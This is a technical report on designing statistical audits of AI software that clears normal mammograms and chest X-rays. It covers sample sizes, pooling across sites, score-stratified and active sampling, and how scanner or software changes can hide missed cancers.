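Tang and colleagues suggest getting a planning figure by adding up the probabilities of disease that the algorithm gives to the patients it classifies as negative. This is reasonable for a first guess at the sample size if the AI score is a well-calibrated probability, which it often isn't. The sum would be a poor basis for an alarm, because software that has started to miss cancers may be giving them low scores. The hospital's own baseline count is safer, and it should cover as many exams as possible.

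### One site may not have enough exams

The median screening unit in PRAIM examined 40,101 women in about 20 months. If the software tagged 56.7% of their exams as normal, as it did in the whole study, the unit would have had about 23,000 exams to clear. Even if radiologists re-read all of them, they could expect to find only 3.9 misses at the baseline rate and 7.8 if that rate doubled.

To keep false alarms below 5%, the unit would have to set its alarm at eight misses, and a doubling of the miss rate would then trigger it only 52% of the time. At a unit in the upper quartile, with 47,858 women, it would trigger only slightly more often, 57% of the time. To reach 80%, the median unit would need to re-read all its cleared exams for nearly four years. It would save no reading time during those years, and the software would probably change several times, as it did during PRAIM.

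A full re-read at the median unit could still detect larger failures, with about 90% power for a tripling. A site this size can use an audit to rule out a serious breakdown, but cannot rely on it to detect a doubling.

It also cannot reach the number it needs by adding diagnostic exams, in which misses would be more common. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the certificate covers only organised population screening, not symptomatic patients or diagnostic work.

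### Why a fixed percentage does not work

A rule such as "re-read 5% of cleared exams" is easy to write into a contract and seems fair to large and small hospitals alike. But power depends on the number of misses in the sample, and the same percentage produces very different numbers at different hospitals. The next table shows the power to detect a doubling from the chest baseline, with the alarm set each time to keep false alarms at or below 5%:

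| Exams cleared during the audit period | Power if 5% are re-read | Power if 10% are re-read |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 14% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 54% |
| 200,000 | 84% | 97% |

Both rules are close to useless for the smallest hospital. The largest hospital gets good power from a 5% sample and could probably put the effort of reading another 5% to better use. In breast screening, a 10% sample at the median PRAIM unit would contain 2,300 exams and detect a doubling less than 5% of the time.

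A rule should therefore specify a number of re-reads, calculated from the baseline and the rise the hospital wants to detect. If a site cannot reach that number in a reasonable time, it should state what rise it can detect instead. A percentage can still help spread the work over the year, once somebody has checked that it adds up to enough exams.

The percentage itself matters only when radiologists re-read a large share of a fixed set of exams, because fewer exams then remain uncertain. The finite population correction accounts for this by multiplying the variance of the estimated miss rate by 1 − f, where f is the share re-read. This reduces the standard error by only 5% when f is 10%, but by 29% when f is 50%.

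The correction also lowers the upper limit given by the rule of three. If a site re-reads 11,500 of its 23,000 cleared exams and finds no misses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of six misses in the whole set. Tang and colleagues give an exact method that counts the ways of drawing a sample with no misses from a fixed set, and its one-sided 95% upper limit is four.

Whether to use the correction depends on what the hospital wants to know. If it wants to know how many of this year's patients wrongly received a normal report, perhaps to decide whether to re-read all the remaining exams, it should apply the correction, because a full re-read would give the exact number. If it wants to know whether the software has got worse, it should not, because this year's patients are only a sample of those the software might have cleared. A full re-read at the median PRAIM unit might find six misses,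 for example, but chance could have produced a higher count than expected at the baseline rate or a lower one than expected at double that rate.

### Pooling sites

The obvious remedy is to pool exams from sites that use the same software. PRAIM's 12 sites had 262,055 exams tagged as normal, so an audit of 53,300 would have covered about a fifth of them, or roughly 4,400 per site over 20 months.

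A manufacturer could gather enough exams much faster. Vara reports more than 250,000 screenings a month on its platform. If the software cleared 56.7% of these, it would clear the 53,300 exams needed for the audit in less than two weeks, and re-reading that many would cover about 3% of a year's cleared exams. Constantin found that the company's market-share figures differ between three documents, so its volume figure may also deserve some caution, but half that volume would still supply enough exams within a month.

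Sites should pool their counts of exams and misses, not their upper limits. Suppose ten hospitals each re-read 1,000 exams and find no misses. Each has an upper limit of 3 misses per 1,000, and averaging the ten limits still gives 3 per 1,000. Pooled, their 10,000 re-reads without a miss give an upper limit of 0.3 per 1,000 for the overall rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining figures from the rule of three makes the result increasingly pessimistic.

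Pooling works best when the cause of the rise is common to all the sites, as with a faulty software update. It works badly when the trouble is local. Vara itself warns that performance can drift when a system meets new hardware, sites with different workflows or a changing screening population, and PRAIM's sites used mammography equipment from five vendors. The table below supposes that 12 sites of equal size share an audit of 53,300 breast exams, and that misses rise at only one of them:

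| Misses at the affected site | Pooled miss rate compared with baseline | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At baseline | 1.00 times | 4% |
| Doubled | 1.08 times | 7% |
| Tripled | 1.17 times | 12% |
| Ten times as many | 1.75 times | 62% |

The pooled audit would almost never detect a doubling of the error rate at one hospital, and it would miss a tenfold rise more than a third of the time. An acceptable pooled result is therefore weak evidence about any particular hospital.

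Also checking each site's own count would avoid most of this loss. With about 4,400 re-reads, a site should find 0.8 misses on average at baseline and 7.6 after a tenfold rise. An alarm at five misses per site would catch the tenfold rise 87% of the time. The chance of a false alarm at any of the twelve sites at baseline is only about 1%.

This second alarm requires no extra re-reads, as long as the auditors record where each exam came from. They should also record the scanner model and software version, because a fault in one vendor's equipment could affect several sites without being detectable at any one of them. But each further division of the data makes a false alarm more likely, so the auditors should choose the groups before they see the results. Dividing the sample cannot reliably reveal a doubling at a single small site, since even re-reading every exam there would not do so.

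## How much does sampling by AI score save?

In a favourable case, sampling by AI score takes about 40% fewer re-reads than uniform random sampling. In breast screening, the saving is probably about a quarter at best if the software clears 70% of exams or fewer. The saving is limited because exams whose scores clearly suggest cancer are above the clearing threshold and have already gone to a radiologist. Among the rest, the score only weakly separates missed cancers from normal exams.

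Exams just below the threshold contain more misses than the others, so radiologists who concentrate on them will find more misses per hour. The audit may not be more efficient, however, because a sample can yield nearly four times as many misses as a uniform sample of the same size without measuring the miss rate any more precisely.

### Bands, rates and weights

To draw a stratified sample, staff sort the cleared exams into bands by AI score, choose a sampling rate for each band, and pick exams at random from each band at that rate. Higher-scoring bands get higher rates, so the raw share of misses in the sample overstates the miss rate. Sampling weights correct for this. An exam's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. If radiologists re-read one exam in ten from a band, each miss they find there counts as ten.

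Suppose the software has cleared 100,000 chest X-rays and 100 of them are misses, which is the chest baseline of 1 per 1,000. The misses lean towards the higher scores:

| Band | Cleared exams | Misses | Misses per 1,000 | Re-reads | Sampling weight | Misses expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 10% | 10,000 | 60 | 6 | 1,750 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Next 30% | 30,000 | 30 | 1 | 2,150 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
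| Lowest 60% | 60,000 | 10 | 0.17 | 1,750 | 34.3 | 0.3 |

Radiologists re-read 5,650 exams in all and can expect to find about 13 misses. If they find 11 in the top band, 2 in the middle and none in the lowest, the weighted count is 11 × 5.7 + 2 × 14.0 + 0 × 34.3, or about 91 misses, which is 0.91 per 1,000 exams.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, published in 1952. It is unbiased because a miss in the lowest band has one chance in 34.3 of entering the sample and counts as 34.3 misses if it does, so on average it adds exactly one to the total. The same holds in the other bands, even if the AI scores are useless, provided that every exam has some chance of selection and the radiologists recognise every miss.

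The scores affect only the precision. When misses are rare, each miss among the cleared exams adds roughly its sampling weight (exactly, the weight minus one) to the variance of the estimated total. In the example the variance is 60 × 5.7 + 30 × 14.0 + 10 × 34.3, or about 1,100, so the standard deviation is 33 misses. A uniform sample of 9,060 exams, the size needed to detect a doubling from the chest baseline, gives every exam a weight of 11.0. Its variance is 100 × 11.0, also about 1,100. The stratified sample is therefore as precise with 5,650 re-reads as the uniform one is with 9,060.

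If the hospital raises an alarm when the weighted count reaches an estimated 160 misses, it will get a false alarm just under 5% of the time and detect a doubling in misses about 80% of the time, as long as misses double in every band.

It should set that alarm level from the baseline figures, before the audit. The usual way to estimate the variance from the sample is to add up the squared weights of the misses found. In the example this gives a standard deviation of 27 instead of 33, because the lowest band produced no misses and added nothing to the sum. The lowest band will produce no misses in three audits out of four. Yet by the rule of three, finding no misses in 1,750 re-reads is compatible with as many as 103 misses in that band.

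### How to divide the re-reads

The split in the table follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For rare misses it says that the number of re-reads in band h should be proportional to

N_h × √p_h / √c_h

where N_h is the number of cleared exams in the band, p_h its miss rate and c_h the cost of re-reading one exam. (The cost term is a later addition to Neyman's rule.) If exams in the top band took twice as long to re-read as the others, its share of the re-reads would fall from 31% to 24%.

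With equal costs, a short derivation shows how much any split can save. Let w_h be a band's share of the cleared exams, m_h its share of the misses and a_h its share of the re-reads. A band's sampling weight is proportional to w_h/a_h, and m_h of the misses carry that weight. Under uniform sampling a_h equals w_h, so every weight is the same. Dividing one variance by the other gives

variance relative to uniform sampling = Σ (w_h m_h / a_h)

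One extra re-read in band h reduces this sum in proportion to w_h m_h / a_h². In the best split that benefit is equal in all bands, because otherwise the hospital could gain by moving re-reads from one band to another. So a_h must be proportional to √(w_h m_h), which is Neyman's rule in another form, and the lowest variance that any split can reach is

(Σ √(w_h m_h))²

The square roots for the three bands are 0.245, 0.300 and 0.245. They add up to 0.790, which squared is 0.62. Since the variance is inversely proportional to the number of re-reads, the sample can shrink by 38%.

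According to the formula, the savings are large only if misses cluster strongly in the exams with the highest AI scores. With two bands, the top 10% of cleared exams by AI score would have to contain 80% of the misses to halve the sample, and 96% to cut it by three quarters.

A hospital will never know each band's share of the misses exactly, but moderate errors increase the variance only slightly. If the three bands really held 40, 40 and 20 misses, the split in the table would give a variance ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the best possible split.

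Sorting exams into bands barely reduces the variance unless the sampling rates differ between bands. If radiologists re-read the same percentage of each band, the variance in the example falls by only 0.3%.

### Finding more misses is not the same as measuring them better

The next table compares ways of dividing the same number of re-reads among the three bands:

| Share of re-reads in the top, middle and lowest bands | Misses found per 1,000 re-reads | Variance relative to uniform sampling |
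|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% (uniform) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 31%, 38%, 31% (Neyman) | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.9 | 1.00 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 5.0 | 1.88 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 6.0 | overall rate unknown |

The third row puts 60% of the re-reads where 60% of the misses are. Radiologists would find almost four times as many misses as with a uniform sample, but the estimate of the miss rate would be no better. This is because only 565 of the 5,650 re-reads would fall in the lowest band, each with a weight of 106, so a single miss there would roughly double the estimate. The problem is worse in the fourth row. Radiologists would find five times as many misses, but the hospital would need 88% more re-reads than with a uniform sample to estimate the miss rate equally well.

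Re-reading only the top band finds six times as many misses per exam as uniform sampling and gives a precise count for that band. But 40 of the 100 misses lie outside it and are never re-read, so weighting cannot account for them. The hospital could estimate the total by multiplying the top-band count by 100/60, but this assumes that the band still contains the same share of misses as at baseline, which an audit ought to check.

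Yield is the right measure if the aim is to find patients who need to come back, or to collect missed cases for the manufacturer to study. A hospital that re-read all 10,000 exams in the top band would find 60 of the 100 patients. But doing this routinely would in effect lower the hospital's clearing threshold, and changing the threshold directly would be simpler.

### Where cancers lie on the score scale

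The most detailed breakdown comes from BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) covers 99,489 old exams, scored from 1 to 10 with Transpara, a commercial product. The 10% of exams with the top score included 617 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 87 of the 195 interval cancers. Under any sensible clearing threshold, a radiologist would read those exams, so an audit of cleared exams would not include them.

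Scores 1 to 7, which the manufacturer classes as low risk, covered 71% of the exams and included 21 of the cancers found at screening, with two to four at each score. Score 1 covered more than twice as many exams as any other low score but included only three of these cancers. The cancer rate may therefore rise slightly with the score, but the counts are too small to be sure. The low-risk group also had 64 interval cancers, with 6 to 13 at each score. Score 8 included 21 cancers found at screening, as many as scores 1 to 7 combined.

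Hovda and colleagues, whose study of a million Norwegian exams used Vara's software, counted the cancers among the lowest-scoring 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% of exams. Of the 423 screen-detected cancers in the lowest 90%, more than half were in the top ninth of that group. Putting both sets of counts into the variance formula gives these ratios:

| Software and share of exams cleared | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers included |
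|---|---|---|
| Transpara, 71% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Vara, 70% | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Transpara, 90% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Vara, 90% | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The three-band example therefore resembles Vara's software at a threshold that clears 90% of exams. In PRAIM the software tagged only 57% of exams as normal. The ratios slightly overstate the savings because the calculation treats the hospital as knowing in advance how these particular cancers are distributed. But the figure for Vara at 70% uses only two bands, and finer bands would probably save a little more.

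An audit would find some cancers of both kinds, since radiologists can see a minority of interval cancers when they re-read the old images. If a quarter of the interval cancers in every band were visible, the ratios for Vara would be about 0.90 with 70% of exams cleared and 0.78 with 90% cleared. At the 70% threshold, the breast audit would shrink from 53,300 re-reads to between 39,000 and 48,000. Even 39,000 is more exams than the median PRAIM unit had available to clear, so sampling by score would not make up for the unit's small size.

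Other studies also found interval cancers all along the scale. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, which used the same version of Transpara in one Norwegian county, 122 of 305 interval cancers had the top score. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that 143 of 429 had the top score in a Swedish study. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 17 of 46 had the top score, and 19 of the other 29 scored 7 or less.

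The scores still carry some signal. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, another Norwegian study, followed 116,495 women through at least three rounds of screening. In women who developed an interval cancer, the mean score at the third round was 33 for the affected breast and 8 for the opposite breast. For cancers found at screening, the mean was 83. But scores for interval cancers varied widely, and the AI would not have cleared the exams with the highest scores.

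A raised score may also reflect something other than the cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) covers American women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, 18 of whom developed cancer after a negative screen. The software had given 8 of them a low score, 9 an intermediate score and 1 an elevated score. It had marked the wrong part of the breast in 7 of the 10 women with intermediate or elevated scores.

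Finding no cancers among the lowest-scoring exams in a test set does not show that a hospital can stop re-reading such exams. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (Park, Witowski and colleagues, 2025) reports no cancers in the lowest-scoring 43.8% of exams in a test set from New York University, but the cut-off was the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, so no counted cancer could fall below it. The study also counted only cancers with a pathology report within 120 days of the mammogram, which leaves out most interval cancers. Neyman's rule would assign no re-reads to a band with no misses, so a hospital that followed it literally could never find out if misses began to occur there.

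Miss counts at different thresholds give a rough estimate of the saving for chest X-rays. Based on the clinically relevant misses in the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, a hospital that cleared exams at the default threshold would save about 13% of its re-reads by using the cautious threshold to divide those exams into two bands. The approximate counts from the second Danish study suggest a saving of about a quarter. Patients in both studies were sicker than those in the chest example, so the saving there could differ.

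### Choosing exams one by one

Sampling by band gives every exam in a band the same chance of selection. Machine-learning researchers have developed methods that give each item its own chance, based on a prediction of how likely the model is to be wrong about it. None of the experiments below used medical images.

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, worked out the best chances for a simple error count. If u is the estimated probability that a cleared exam is a miss and R is the estimated overall miss rate, the chance of selecting that exam should be proportional to

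√((1 − 2R)u + R²)

When misses are rare, this is close to √u, which is Neyman's rule with a separate band for every exam. The R² term gives even an exam with u = 0 a small chance of being sampled. In a test on a spam filter, 70 emails chosen this way gave about the same accuracy as 200 chosen at random, or 65% fewer. But the filter misclassified 2.45% of emails, roughly 25 times the chest baseline. The pool also included the emails the filter was least certain about, whereas the clearing threshold removes the most doubtful exams before an audit begins.

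In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) studied much rarer outcomes, with more than 3,000 negatives for every positive in one dataset. They derive the optimal sampling chances for a broad family of performance measures. For a miss rate, their minimum variance is the band formula above with infinitely fine bands. Their method divides items into 256 bins by classifier score and updates the sampling rates as labels come in.

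On a dataset for matching product records, random sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured informative items. Stratified sampling at equal rates did about as badly, as expected from the 0.3% figure above. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to sample size, so random sampling would need about ten times as many labels to match the better methods. An audit of cleared exams could not save nearly that much. The target here was the F1 score, which ignores negative items that the classifier correctly identifies. Almost all the relevant items therefore had high scores or belonged to the rare class, and the classifier could identify many of them.

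Marchant and Rubinstein also found that updating the rates helped little when the initial predictions were accurate. An audit would provide even less data for updating them, since 5,650 re-reads would find only about 13 misses. A hospital can probably get most of the benefit by setting its bands once, using cancers found while radiologists still read every exam.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, select items one at a time and can retrain a second model, called a surrogate, after each label. The surrogate predicts where the model under test is likely to fail. Because the chances change as the test proceeds, the sampling weights need a more elaborate formula. If the pool holds N exams, radiologists will re-read M of them, and the m-th exam had probability q of selection at its turn, its weight in the average is

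v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

With uniform sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is one. The weights also become one if radiologists re-read the whole pool, because there is no selection to correct for. On standard image datasets, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the easier tasks and about half as many for the hardest.

Those savings may not carry over to counting misses. For a right-or-wrong outcome, Kossen and colleagues select items in proportion to the predicted probability of error, without the square root. In the three-band example, this produces the 60%, 30%, 10% split, which finds many misses but has no advantage in variance. They measured accuracy by the median squared error over many runs, which a few very bad runs hardly affect. Most of their tests also used a graded loss instead of an error count. *Prediction-Powered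 Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a root-mean-square prediction instead, which restores the square root for a right-or-wrong outcome.

Kossen and colleagues' advice on choosing the surrogate is more useful for an audit. They recommend against relying on the tested model's own uncertainty, which did worse than random sampling in one experiment. A simple random forest did best in that experiment, apparently because it made different mistakes from the neural network under test. A hospital could apply the same idea by running a second company's software on the cleared exams. If that software flagged half of the misses and 1% of the other exams, using flagged and unflagged exams as the two bands would give a variance ratio of 0.60, as good as the best result in the Norwegian table.

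Later work has reduced the computation the method needs but has not made its estimates much more accurate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a small, fixed surrogate model to test larger language models on text classification. This reduced estimation error by a median of 32%, close to the saving in the three-band example. The method failed on one dataset because many of the labels were wrong, and radiologists' mistakes could cause the same problem in an audit.

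Prediction-powered inference instead uses the predictions in the estimate itself. In an audit, staff would run a predictor on every cleared exam and calculate the average predicted miss rate. Radiologists would then re-read a sample of the exams, and staff would subtract the prediction for each sampled exam from the radiologist's finding. Adding the average difference to the predicted rate would correct its bias. With the best adjustment, the variance falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between the estimate and the correction.

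That correlation is tiny when misses are rare, because even a good predictor is wrong about most of the exams it flags if only one exam in a thousand is a miss. In the three-band example, with a uniform sample and each band's miss rate as the prediction, the correction reduces the variance by 0.3%. With the second company's software as the predictor, the reduction would be about 2%, compared with 40% from using the same software to choose which exams to re-read.

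Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine both ideas, choosing items where the prediction is likely to be furthest from the truth. With 500 labels, the combination generally beat random sampling on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, although one setting of the method only matched random sampling on one of the image datasets. On both image datasets, random sampling beat the earlier method of Kossen and colleagues, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also derives an optimal way to choose inputs when a cheap rating is available alongside an expensive human one. It suggests applying the rule to coarse groups, similar to score bands, but leaves experiments to future work.

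Kossen and colleagues give every item a minimum chance of selection, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do so by mixing in some uniform sampling. A hospital can do the same with bands. If it drew half of its re-reads uniformly and half by Neyman's rule, it would gain protection against misleading scores, and the saving in the three-band example would fall only from 38% to 31%.

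## What does a score-based sample overlook?

A sample guided by the AI score is weakest at finding confident misses, which are those the AI scored very low. Neyman's rule bases sampling rates on where past misses occurred, so it gives the lowest-scoring exams the lowest rate. If a new fault starts causing misses among those exams, radiologists will re-read few of them. A hospital can protect itself by choosing part of the sample without using the score, which has little drawback in the three-band example.

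AI normally gives a few cancers very low scores. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* lists 1,254 cancers by AI score on a scale of 1 to 10, and 26 of them scored 1. Radiologists found only three of these at screening. The other 23 were interval cancers, many of which nobody could have seen on the screening images. But some low-scoring interval cancers are visible on re-reading, including 7 of the 19 in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*.

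### How a finding gets a very low score

A score-based sample can overlook a finding that the AI never learned to recognize. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained a model on chest X-rays that were either normal or showed one or more of three common diseases. They excluded every image with any of six other conditions, including pneumothorax and fractures. When they tested the model on images that included those conditions, it tended to classify them as "no disease".

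The overall loss of accuracy was small because the model could still flag an image in which an unfamiliar disease appeared beside a familiar one. It did worse when the unfamiliar disease appeared alone. This is worrying for clearing software, which might clear a patient with one unusual problem and an otherwise healthy chest. Commercial products cover many more findings than this research model did, but no training set contains every disease.

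The type of scanner can also lower the AI's scores. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports how one commercial algorithm scored 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three devices. Cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a median score of 75 out of 100 on the Siemens device and 74 on the GE, but only 28 on the Philips. The developer had trained the algorithm mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

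With one threshold for all three devices, the algorithm failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers imaged on the Philips device, 2 of 62 on the Siemens and 2 of 20 on the GE. The product is meant to assist radiologists, but if a hospital had used that threshold to clear exams, the miss rate would have been about 22 per 10,000 on the Philips device and 2 per 10,000 on the Siemens.

Even on the same scanner, a software upgrade can change how often an AI recalls women. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries and colleagues describe one such upgrade to mammography machines in Scotland. Before the upgrade, the AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month, and afterwards 24% to 39%. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed. The team traced the jump to the upgrade by checking the image headers, the technical data stored with each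 image.

Changes in the patient group are harder to separate from changes in equipment. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues set thresholds for Google's mammography AI using exams from about 2016, then ran it silently at 12 London sites in 2023 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The AI flagged 11% to 12% of women, well above the target, so the team raised the threshold after about two weeks. They relied mainly on the recall rate because few cancers had accumulated. Recall varied so much from week to week that gradual drift would have been hard to see.

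Scores rose in Scotland and London. Higher scores send more exams to radiologists, who soon notice the extra work. The Philips scores were too low, an error that makes the software look more efficient because fewer exams go to radiologists.

### Why the fault can hide itself

The AI score determines which exams the software clears and, in a score-based audit, which of those radiologists are likely to re-read. A fault that lowers the scores of exams with cancer therefore pushes them below the clearing threshold and into the score bands sampled least.

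The Philips exams show how low a missed cancer can score. When Blum and colleagues lowered the threshold from 23 to 16, the best value for that device alone, the algorithm caught only 4 of the 12 cancers it had missed. The other eight scored below 16, while a quarter of all Siemens exams, nearly all of them healthy, scored 21 or more. If a hospital had ranked its cleared exams across devices, thousands of normal Siemens mammograms would have ranked above those eight cancers.

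Sampling weights still keep the estimated miss rate unbiased, but the estimate becomes less precise. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that the variance can become very large when an item with a large error had only a small chance of selection. In a test on a survey about a presidential candidate, using a prediction model trained on little data, choosing respondents by the model's uncertainty gave noisier results than choosing them uniformly.

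### The three-band example with a new fault

In the example, the lowest-scoring band holds 60,000 of the 100,000 cleared chest X-rays but only 10 of the 100 misses. Suppose a new fault adds 100 misses to that band, doubling the overall miss rate. Radiologists re-read 10,000 exams, and the hospital sets its alarm on the weighted count of misses, keeping false alarms at about 5%.

| How the re-reads are divided (top, middle, lowest band) | Re-reads in the lowest band | New misses expected in the sample | Weight of each | Chance of an alarm |
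|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (10%, 30%, 60%) | 6,000 | 10 | 10 | 84% |
| Neyman (31%, 38%, 31%) | 3,100 | 5 | 19 | 87% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1,000 | 1.7 | 60 | 62% |
| Top band only | 0 | 0 | none | 5%, all false |

Neyman's rule does better here than one might expect from its five expected misses, because each counts as 19 and together they add almost 100 to the estimate. The alarm level is also lower, at about 144 weighted misses instead of 160, because the count varies less at baseline. But the estimate is less precise after the fault, as its variance goes from 38% lower than with uniform sampling to 28% higher.

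Score-based sampling compares less favourably with uniform sampling if the hospital used the score to audit fewer exams. A uniform sample of 9,060 exams has an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in misses, whichever score bands the new misses fall in. A score-based sample of 5,650 has the same chance if misses double in every band, but only about a 70% chance if all the new misses are in the lowest band.

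Radiologists who re-read only the top band would examine all 10,000 of its exams and find the same 60 misses as before. This result would reassure the hospital even though its total number of misses had doubled. Neither a larger sample from that band nor better radiologists would reveal the additional misses, which are outside the band.

Misses in the lowest band are so rare that a separate alarm for it is worthwhile. With Neyman's rule, radiologists should find only about 0.5 misses there at baseline. An alarm set at three misses would go off falsely less than 2% of the time and detect the new fault 92% of the time. It needs no extra re-reads but slightly raises the overall false alarm rate.

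### Keeping part of the sample random

A hospital can set a minimum sampling rate for every band. In the example, uniform sampling covers 10% of each band, so the minimum might be half that, or 5%. Neyman's rule already covers slightly more than 5% of the lowest band. The 60%, 30%, 10% split covers less than 2% of it, so the hospital would need to add 2,000 re-reads there to reach the minimum, and could take them from the top band.

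Alternatively, it can mix a uniform sample with an enriched one. Li and colleagues calculate an exam's chance of selection in such a mixture as

(1 − ρ) × enriched chance + ρ × uniform chance

where ρ is the uniform share. The exam's sampling weight is one divided by the result. With ρ at one half, an exam in the lowest band has a 10% chance under uniform sampling and 5.2% under Neyman's rule. The average is 7.6%, which gives a weight of 13.2. In the top band, the chances are 10% and 31%, and the weight is 4.9.

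When auditors pool the two halves of the sample, an exam's weight is the same whichever half it came from, because either half could have picked it. The uniform half picks one exam in 20, but giving its exams a weight of 20 would ignore their chance of selection in the other half. If staff draw the halves separately and an exam can turn up in both, its chance of selection is one minus the chance that both draws leave it out. For the lowest band, that is 1 − 0.95 × 0.974, or about 7.5%, and the weight is 13.4. Radiologists need to re-read a duplicate only once.

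The next table compares the remedies, again with 10,000 re-reads:

| Design | New misses expected in the sample | Variance relative to uniform, before the fault | Variance relative to uniform, after the fault | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 5.2 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 87% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.7 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 62% |
| The same, with at least 5% of each band | 5.0 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 86% |
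| Half uniform, half top band | 5.0 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 79% |
| Half uniform, half Neyman | 7.6 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 89% |

The half-Neyman mixture is the best of these. It keeps most of the saving while the software works normally, and after the fault it is as precise as a uniform sample. The exact tie is a coincidence of the numbers, but in any mixture that is half uniform, no exam can have more than twice its uniform weight, so the variance is at most twice that of a uniform sample, wherever the misses are.

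Li and colleagues propose choosing ρ from estimates of where the errors lie. Their basic method would set ρ to zero in the example, because Neyman's rule is already best for the baseline misses. They also offer a version that allows for errors in the estimates, but someone must decide how large those errors might be. Past data are of little help in deciding this for a fault that has not happened yet. A hospital should therefore fix the uniform share as a matter of policy and not reduce it after a run of good audits.

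### Extra bands for scanners and patients

If the hospital knows the likely cause of a fault, it can put the exams that might be affected in their own band. Suppose a new scanner produced 6,000 of the 60,000 exams in the lowest band, and all 100 new misses are among them. If radiologists allocated re-reads by Neyman's rule without regard to the scanner, they would still expect to find about five of the misses. If they instead used 1,000 of the band's 3,100 re-reads on the new scanner's exams, they could expect to find about 17, each with a weight of only 6.

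If the fault is unrelated to the scanner and the new misses are spread evenly through the band, radiologists would still expect to find five. The estimate would be somewhat less precise, because exams from the older scanners would now carry a weight of about 26. That small loss of precision is worth accepting to cover the months after an installation or upgrade. The hospital can also rank exams by score within each scanner, so that exams from a scanner with low scores do not all fall in the bottom band.

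An audit can support only a limited number of score bands. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected data on 498 mammography machines in the United Kingdom. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software, for a total of 36 combinations of model and software. With three score bands for each combination, a national audit of 10,000 exams would have an average of fewer than 100 re-reads per band. Dividing the exams further by image processing and radiation dose would leave even fewer.

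A single hospital has far fewer combinations and can get the software version from the image headers. For a national programme, it would be more practical to create a temporary band for any recent change and record the other details for later analysis.

The same approach works for groups of patients. Nash and colleagues recommend monitoring AI separately in different patient subgroups and clinical environments. A hospital that starts sending X-rays from a new clinic to the software could re-read those exams at a higher rate for the first few months. But extra bands help only with changes that somebody anticipated, so they cannot replace the random share.

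### Choosing exams with a second algorithm

A second algorithm could choose exams without using the first one's score, for example by comparing each image with its written report. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues did this in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the study of 25,104 chest X-rays mentioned earlier. Their system flagged an exam if the image seemed to show something important that the report had left out.

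It flagged 5,289 exams, or 21%. An external radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed them in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those as clinically relevant: 25 nodules, 6 pneumothoraces and 4 consolidations.

This is an efficient way to find missed abnormalities, but it does not give a miss rate, because nobody re-read the 19,815 exams that the system did not flag. If radiologists had re-read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, the 95% upper limit would still have been about 20 more misses. The system also could not flag any finding outside its fixed list.

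AI-cleared exams have no radiologist's report to compare with the image. This also limits the method in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), which uses language models to check a brain-bleed detector against radiologists' reports. When the only report is the clearing software's own "normal", the comparison only shows whether a second algorithm detects an abnormality.

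The auditing algorithm needs to come from a different developer than the AI that cleared the exams. The one that Topff and colleagues tested belongs to Oxipit and is also the basis of ChestLink. If a hospital used it to audit the exams that ChestLink had cleared, it would probably classify nearly all of them as normal too.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford (2025, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*) trained five neural networks to check a commercial product that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The networks don't need a radiology report. The more of them that disagree with the product, the less confidence a radiologist should have in its result.

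The test set contained 1,315 scans with a bleed, and the product missed 532 of them. At least one of the five networks disagreed with the product on 415 of those misses (78%), but also on 45% of its correct negative results. If an audit used any disagreement to define a band, the formula for stratified samples gives a sample only about 11% smaller for the same precision.

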